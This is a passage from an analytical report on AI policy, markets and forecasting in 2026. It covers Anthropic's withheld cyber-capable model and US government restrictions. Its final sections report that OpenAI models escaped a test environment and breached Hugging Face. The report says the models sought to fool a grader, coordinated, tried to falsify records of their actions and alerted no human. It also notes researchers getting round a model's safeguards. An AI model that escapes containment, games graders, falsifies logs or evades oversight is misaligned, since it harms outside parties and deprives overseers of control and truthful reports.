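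The plug-ins cannot account for the whole decline. Shares in Salesforce, a large maker of business software, had fallen about 45 percent over twelve months, most of which came before Cowork. The BIS (2026), an organisation of central banks, reported that worries about high valuations and heavy capital spending were also unsettling large technology shares. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares dropped again in late February, then rebounded somewhat when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the affected companies.

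*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a small event study, examined 31 companies around three announcements that winter. Its clearest results come from 24 February, when trading volume in eight sellers of older business services was about twice the expected level. But volume also roughly doubled in the comparison group of seven software and infrastructure companies. Those companies may have been exposed to AI agents themselves, or the whole sector may have been turbulent, and the sample is too small to tell which.

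### What share prices can and cannot reveal about risk

In both episodes investors worried about profits. They sold Nvidia shares because they thought companies might need fewer chips, and software shares because they thought customers might need fewer subscriptions. Because R1's weights were open, its developer also could not withdraw the model if people misused it. Misuse would mostly harm people who own no shares in these companies, so share prices are unlikely to reflect that risk.

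A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to pay its owners. Harm to other people lowers the price only if the company is likely to bear some of the cost through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a risky AI system. The release has a 90 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs everyone else $5 trillion. The shares should be worth about 0.9 × $200 billion, or $180 billion, so the price should rise by 80 percent. Investors who fully understood the danger could still bid up the price, even though the expected harm to everyone else is 0.1 × $5 trillion, or $500 billion.

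Expectations of extinction are harder still to detect in prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that money is worthless to investors in a future where they are all dead. If investors come to believe that humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out before 2040, a payment due that year loses a tenth of its value whether it comes from a share or a government bond, so the price of the share relative to the bond stays the same.

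Interest rates should in theory be more informative. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more, and long-term rates should rise. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so both expectations should raise rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 major AI releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. In their simplest model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or to think an extreme outcome, good or bad, less likely. They list several other explanations and say that their data cannot decide among them.

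*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of that study to more open-weight models and found that yields tended to rise around their release. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero. Bond yields are therefore not yet a usable measure of how worried investors are about AI.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people may pay extra for AI shares as insurance. Someone who fears losing a job to AI can buy part of a company that would profit. A high price for AI shares therefore doesn't show that investors are relaxed.

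In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to build daily measures of news about different AI risks, then tested whether investors demanded a higher return from shares that were sensitive to each. Only the measure for misinformation gave a reliable result. Its peaks came mostly from news about AI laws and policy, so it probably reflects uncertainty about regulation more than fear of false information. Shen could not build a usable measure for AI safety failures from the articles, so the study could not test whether investors care about them.

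Share prices can probably help a forecaster most in predicting regulation. If investors thought an accident would lead governments to limit the training of large models, Nvidia's shares should fall within hours, long before any legislature voted. A steady price would be harder to interpret, because investors might think the accident was minor, or that it was serious but governments would do nothing.

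## Claude Mythos, April–July 2026: a withheld model and government restrictions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it chose not to offer to the public. In June the Trump administration made one American company take its two newest models offline and asked another to limit a release. The administration had responded differently to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when President Trump treated it as a reason for American companies to compete harder.

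### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose programming skill also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, it did both without human help and found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill can help defenders repair programs and attackers break into them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld the model because general access could have sped up attacks.

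Anthropic instead gave defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for security work, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for it.

No law required any of this, and neither did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. A footnote in the system card makes this explicit, and the company rated the risk of catastrophe as low. So a forecaster who had studied the policy closely would probably have mispredicted what Anthropic would do with a model like this.

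When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, EFF rejected the comparison with keeping software flaws secret. The comparison fit Mythos Preview exactly, because software makers can fix flaws if they learn of them before others do. Anthropic could also point to more than possible misuses, since the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) judged the restriction necessary.

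### Bankers, investors and everyone else

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes the meeting as urgent, though many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of banks at five. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

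A same-day reaction from a finance ministry is unusually fast, and advance notice probably explains it. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested the model before the announcement, so some officials had time to prepare, unlike in Birkland's focusing events.

The public hardly reacted, as far as polls can show. Even in April, few people named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Officials were the first to react to Mythos, which most people could not try, whereas ChatGPT had attracted users months before it got officials' attention.

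Investors had started reacting before the announcement. On 27 March, after Fortune reported leaked details of the model, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5 percent and those in Okta and Zscaler fell 6 percent, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026). The decline spread to other software companies on 9 April, and *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (Reuters, 2026) attributed it to the withheld model.

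Shares in security companies then recovered and kept rising. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 70 percent between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. Investors seem to have first feared that AI would replace security software, then decided that AI-assisted attacks would increase demand for it. The investment bank Stephens had suggested as much on the day of the first fall. Two months is too long to credit one event with the whole gain, and both companies may have benefited more than their competitors because they were Glasswing partners. Even so, a forecast that Mythos would hurt security companies would have looked badly wrong after eight weeks, despite looking right in the first days.

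### The executive order of 2 June

Congress had little to do with what followed. Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) proposed a bill on testing AI models. But on 9 July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still treated compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

The White House acted first. In late May it invited leading AI executives to watch the president sign an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed one (Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The biggest change was that the government requested up to 30 days to examine a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft, after companies complained that a long review would slow their releases (EDUCAUSE's *President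 Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure with three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
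2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

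The order came eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. President Biden's order on AI had come 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and China's national plan had come 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The new order was also narrower than Biden's, because it dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few Glasswing partners.

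Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. It issued the order under export-control rules, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Those rules also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans.

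Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter did not explain the danger. The company later traced the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

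Almost all the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The government did not publish the technical case for its decision. However, outsiders can easily check Anthropic's claim about weaker models, because most of those models were on sale.

The two sides settled within three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, faster warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the models "no longer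 required" a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a transparent process and technical standards that applied to every company.

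### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a political risk advisory firm.

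On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. No one had ordered OpenAI to wait, but a competitor had just lost its best products overnight, and OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the government would accept a refusal.

### What the LEAP panel had forecast

Forecasters had answered a question about almost exactly this a few weeks earlier. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. In its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.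 The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

The directive against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. The organisers decided it did not count, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already out and the question was about restricting a release. If Anthropic had received the same letter on 8 June, the case for counting it would have been much stronger.

GPT-5.6 fits the wording more closely, because the government intervened over security before the public had the model. The institute wrote that it would watch the case to see whether it met the criteria, but it does not appear to have announced a decision since. The case is hard to judge because the government asked for a delay and OpenAI agreed, which may not count as the government having "restricted" the release.

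The table compares four cases that a loosely worded question might treat as the same thing.

| Case | Did a government limit access? | Before the first public release? | By a binding order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, March 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| US directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Yes, through the company | Yes | No |

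None of them passes all three tests. Without the second test, the question would have resolved yes within two days of the survey closing, and without the third, within 16 days. Whether the administration acted on "safety grounds" is also debatable, because it spoke of national security.

Whether GPT-5.6 counts makes a large difference to the panel's Brier score, a common scoring rule for forecasts. The score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If GPT-5.6 counts, the forecast of 25 percent by 2028 scores (1 − 0.25)², or about 0.56, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50 percent. If it does not count and nothing else qualifies in time, the forecast scores 0.25², or about 0.06.

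The early date would also matter. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year and the experts thought the risk was spread evenly over the period, their 25 percent works out at about 11 percent a year, and about half a percent for the 16 days before GPT-5.6's limited release. A surprise of that size would be a reason to suspect that they underestimated how fast governments would move. But a single surprise does not prove that they were careless, and some of them may have answered before Trump signed the order on 2 June.

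Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision on Mythos showed that AI had reached a dangerous level. They were right that governments would draw the same conclusion, but they expected the EU to act first, as its AI Act would give it new enforcement powers in August. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release, and that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. The first argument held up for Fable 5, at least on the organisers' reading. The argument about voluntary restraint was wrong, because Anthropic's restraint in April drew officials' attention to a danger that they acted on in June.

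Apparently few forecasters on either side considered that a government might use export controls, or make a request rather than issue an order. A planner who cares whether officials will step in before a dangerous model spreads should count June 2026 as a case where they did, however the institute rules. The next survey would be more useful if it had separate questions about orders and requests, and about models before and after release.

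### A government that woke up, or one that improvised

One argument that the government woke up is that its policy had moved so far. The administration had revoked Biden's order, but sixteen months after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, it had asked to examine new models before release and had pulled one from the market. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute that is critical of much of this, thought the June order recognized that the government could not "remain on the sidelines". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had built most of what workable regulation would need, but regretted that it was not compulsory. The order also survived the postponement in May, when opponents had a good chance to stop it.

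Critics thought the government's response during the same weeks was improvised. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed officials' earlier dismissal of the risks. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS repeated, that they had hired no experts and done no preparation, which resulted in an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described an administration that opposed regulation in principle but intervened company by company. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relied on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order told it to set up.

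The most developed criticism is that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. Adam Conner made this argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Under a licensing system, a government sets the standard a product must meet, and decides who may have it early and when everyone else may. By July the administration was doing all three for the most capable American models. Conner conceded that no single step amounted to licensing and that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too. He objected to the lack of published rules, limits or court review. Some people closer to the industry agreed with the label. One of them, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), had argued when Trump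 signed the order that it would work as compulsory approval, and by 26 June considered this proved.

The administration's actions resembled licensing more in effect than in law. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a real permit system because Congress had not authorised one. A company that refused the government's request would therefore have had a decent legal case. But it would have had to fight that case while its product was off the market, and both companies chose to negotiate.

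Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders can therefore only guess from two cases how the government will treat the next model.

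There is good evidence that rivalry with other countries, as well as security, shaped the response. The directive barred foreigners rather than targeting hackers. American organisations got Mythos 5 back while Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad. On 5 June, between the order and the directive, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. None of this suggests that the government wanted less powerful AI. RANE nevertheless thought the restrictions could backfire by slowing American companies and helping Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

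Retaliation is another possible motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a risk to military supply chains. The dispute may have affected how harshly the government treated Fable 5, but it cannot explain the request to OpenAI two weeks later.

The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Senior officials came to take seriously one danger, that AI would help people break into banks, utilities and government systems, which fits the definition of a wake-up moment. They then acted with the powers they already had, much as Italy's privacy regulator did with ChatGPT in 2023. Officials can use existing powers quickly because they don't need a new law, but they have to fit the problem to the power, as when the Commerce Department had to treat a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards as an export.

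The government's actions in June 2026 are relevant to the plan to draft laws in advance and hold them until a crisis. The government was alarmed and in a hurry, but it got most of what it wanted through a letter and a request, without needing a law. That also gave it less reason to ask Congress for anything more permanent.

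## The Hugging Face breach, July–December 2026: an accident and its political aftermath

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Two of them got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, and the other was a more capable internal prototype.

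Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

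### Why people called it a warning shot

Writers on AI risk had warned for years that a capable system might pursue a narrow goal by means its makers never intended, and the breach looked like a small example. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also found that the models had got into a few accounts on other services, but reported nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The breach therefore seemed to reveal a serious danger while doing little harm and leaving time to act.

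Experts immediately worried that the industry would fail to learn from the breach. On 24 July Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, urged the company to publish far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

### Two bills, already drafted

The table sorts the main American responses by how much they require. As of early December, none was a binding rule.

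| Date (2026) | Response | Type | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | In a House committee in late November |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | A sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, without new bill text |
| 3 August | Letter from leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | Statement | Asked Sam Altman for a briefing |
| 3 August | Letter from 15 state attorneys general | Statement | Told OpenAI to preserve its data |
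| 26 August | Outside researchers' report | Statement | Published |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces resignation from Anthropic | Statement | – |
| Week of 7 September | Sanders–Casar bill | Proposal | Announced |
| 10 September | Senator Hawley's investigation | Statement, with a demand for information | Opened |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Six companies signed |
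| 3 December | Deadlines under the Accord | Voluntary commitment | First ones fall on 31 December |

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The draft text, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. As in Kingdon's theory, the sponsors already had a solution and attached it to a problem that had just come to public attention.

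The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider the order and challenge it in a federal appeals court, but a request to reconsider would not suspend it. The shutdown power is close to the emergency power that the student columnist in The Progressive wanted Congress to create before a crisis.

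The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the breach and the weak safeguards behind the June directive against Anthropic. The bill's text fits neither very well. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and, as *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out, the breach began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, which excludes the prototype. The government could reply that the breach still counts because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely use that omission.

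The bill's list of incidents covers sabotaged shutdowns, hidden abilities, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It does not clearly cover weak safeguards, such as when researchers trick a model into helping them find software flaws. Even if Congress passes the bill, a repeat of either incident might therefore not trigger the shutdown power.

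In an opinion article, Lieu argued that the government should have a procedure in place before an emergency, because for the June directive it had to improvise with a trade rule. When more companies disclosed hacks by their models, he cited those too as a reason to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may then do better in the House, where Democrats will have control and have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, but it would still need the support of the Senate and the president.

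The FRONTIER Act was also older than the breach. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act and drew it from a wider draft they had published in June. It would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most capable models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The main dispute is over whether to stop states from adding new duties in those areas, as the bill would have done when introduced. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, which is Lieu's condition for supporting a federal standard. The revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

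### Letters, an outside report and a senator's investigation

On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental system without reasonable controls and told it to preserve all relevant data. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay in an AI policy newsletter, describes both letters and interprets them as a sign that investigations might follow. Ignoring a demand to preserve data could hurt a company in a later lawsuit, even though the demand is not a rule.

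OpenAI meanwhile let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and agreed beforehand to answer seven questions. OpenAI could remove passages from their report, though the researchers said it had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

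Their 91-page report came out on 26 August and made the breach look worse. The models already had a way to get the test answers, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, although most people had assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal them. Most of the agents that took part were looking for information that would help them fool the program grading them, but that program never made the check they were trying to beat. Many copies of the models had worked together, some had tried to falsify the record of what they did, and none had alerted a human.

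Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also expected that within six months the best AI agents would probably be able to keep running secretly inside an AI company. The 50% figure is a judgement about how much more would have to go wrong, and other experts could study the same evidence and put it far lower. The six-month prediction is almost a resolvable forecast because it has a date, but outsiders have no agreed way to test it.

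The report has two weaknesses. It did not cover a later episode in which agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help read thousands of pages of records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The political reaction grew in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that the senators were also responding to Coxon, whose complaint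 was about the whole industry.

That week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most restrictive proposal of the year, which would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Congress had failed for years to pass much narrower technology laws, so the proposal matters mainly as a sign of what some politicians were now willing to support.

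The story kept growing for seven weeks, which is a long time for a news story. The outside report, which OpenAI had no legal duty to allow, gave people a new reason for alarm just as the first shock might have worn off.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI agreed to the one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", meaning that the government cannot enforce it. It asks each company for four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board.

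The Accord's wording clearly links it to the breach. The companies promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House was also under pressure from congressional elections five weeks away and from many communities' anger about data centres. Trump used the same occasion to promise more data centres, which suggests that his administration did not want to slow AI down.

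The signatories disagreed about what the Accord meant. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The Accord's text mentions possible future laws, so it supports either reading.

The Accord originally had no dates. A White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said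 the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

These deadlines are easy to check and fairly easy to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report for two years and still have kept its promise.

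The government had acted faster and more forcefully in June, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline three days after their release because of a weakness that researchers had reported. After an actual break-in, the administration took ten weeks to reach a voluntary agreement. This may be because there was less to switch off, since OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype, which was never for sale. Export rules also suit a product with foreign customers better than a laboratory accident. The administration may also have favored OpenAI because the company had better relations with the president. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, while Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department for months. There is no direct evidence that these relations affected the decision.

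### Companies, Europe and investors

The companies acted before any government did. OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. It published little at first. In late July it issued a seven-point update alongside Hugging Face's 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain more. In August, OpenAI (2026) published a technical report with plans to secure its research network, monitor the models' written reasoning, audit their alignment and handle incidents through one central process. Outsiders will find most of these plans hard to verify because they concern internal work.

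Other laboratories looked for similar accidents. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had escaped a test and hacked outside organisations, and Meta revealed another on 6 August. The head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated body to oversee the most capable models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Also in July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it made the slowdown the government's responsibility, so executives could sign it without promising that their companies would stop alone.

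In the EU, the main legal change that summer was the first major amendment to the AI Act, which took effect around the start of August. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, so the breach cannot have prompted the proposal. The EU had less need of a new law because its power to enforce the Act's rules for the most powerful models was due to begin that August. A European response would therefore more likely be an investigation than a bill.

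Share prices offer little direct evidence, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private companies. Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in late September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nobody had paid these prices, but the companies' hopes for them suggest that neither expected the summer's accidents to put investors off.

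### Polls before and after the breach

| Date | Pollster | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov | 72% of voters prefer to slow AI development |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | 66% agree that AI development needs to slow down |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac | 55% say AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 27% of voters think human extinction from AI is likely |
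| June 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 53% fear AI could cost someone in their household a job |
| *21 July 2026* | | *OpenAI discloses its role in the breach* |
| August 2026 | Rutgers University | 59% want strict regulation of AI, 25% minimal regulation |
| 17–20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm; 55% say slowing AI would be good |

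The earlier polls show that Americans had turned against AI before the breach, though the last two rows alone could suggest that the breach was the cause. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation, collected the two older results on slowing AI down, and both are higher than the September 2026 figure. There is therefore no sign in these polls that the breach raised support for a slowdown. They don't prove that support fell, because the wording differed and a group that campaigns on AI policy commissioned the 2023 poll.

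Opinion of AI had also been worsening for reasons unrelated to hacking. The Quinnipiac figure was 11 points higher than a year earlier, and the pollster found growing majorities worried about jobs and education (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported fears of job losses within people's own households. An annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent, which only returned it to about its 2023 level.

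Anger about AI is the most plausible effect of the breach. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of people who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. But that rise took place over nearly two years, and the breach had been public for only the last few weeks of that period. Pew Research Center (2026) last asked its yearly question in late June, just before the breach, so its next survey will give a fairer comparison.

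The breach also did not make AI a pressing issue for voters. Before it, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI that high (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the autumn, very few people still named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Politicians changed their positions considerably between July and September, but as far as the polls can show, public opinion stayed roughly the same.

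### Engineering failure, marketing or panic

Many people saw the breach as a warning about OpenAI rather than about AI. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) treated it as a failure of governance, because OpenAI had given its agents a goal without controls strong enough to keep them within limits. This view has a lot of merit, and a more careful company might well have prevented the breach. OpenAI had deliberately weakened refusals and left out its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) showed that the company had notice of trouble, and *The New York Times* later reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings.

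Poor controls explain how the models got out, but not why they then attacked a company that nobody had mentioned, or why some of them tried to hide it. Some commentators argued that this was also unsurprising, since developers train models to score well on tests and the models had found a possible way to do so. If they are right, similar accidents should be common wherever companies test capable agents, and within about two weeks Anthropic and Meta had reported some. Even if the accident was predictable, it is still a reason for concern, and arguably a stronger one than a freak event would be.

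This disagreement affects policy. If the problem is engineering, companies need the audits, monitoring and better security set out in the Accord. If nobody can yet make such models reliably obey, audits will mostly document the problem rather than fix it, and the case for a slowdown is stronger. The Accord shows that the White House and the companies found it easier to agree on the engineering diagnosis.

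The charge of marketing rests on OpenAI's announcement, which praised the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted the argument that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Marketing may explain some of the announcement's wording, but it hardly explains why OpenAI disclosed the breach. Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI said anything in public, and the breach led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI and slowed its research. OpenAI also invited in researchers who published a damaging report.

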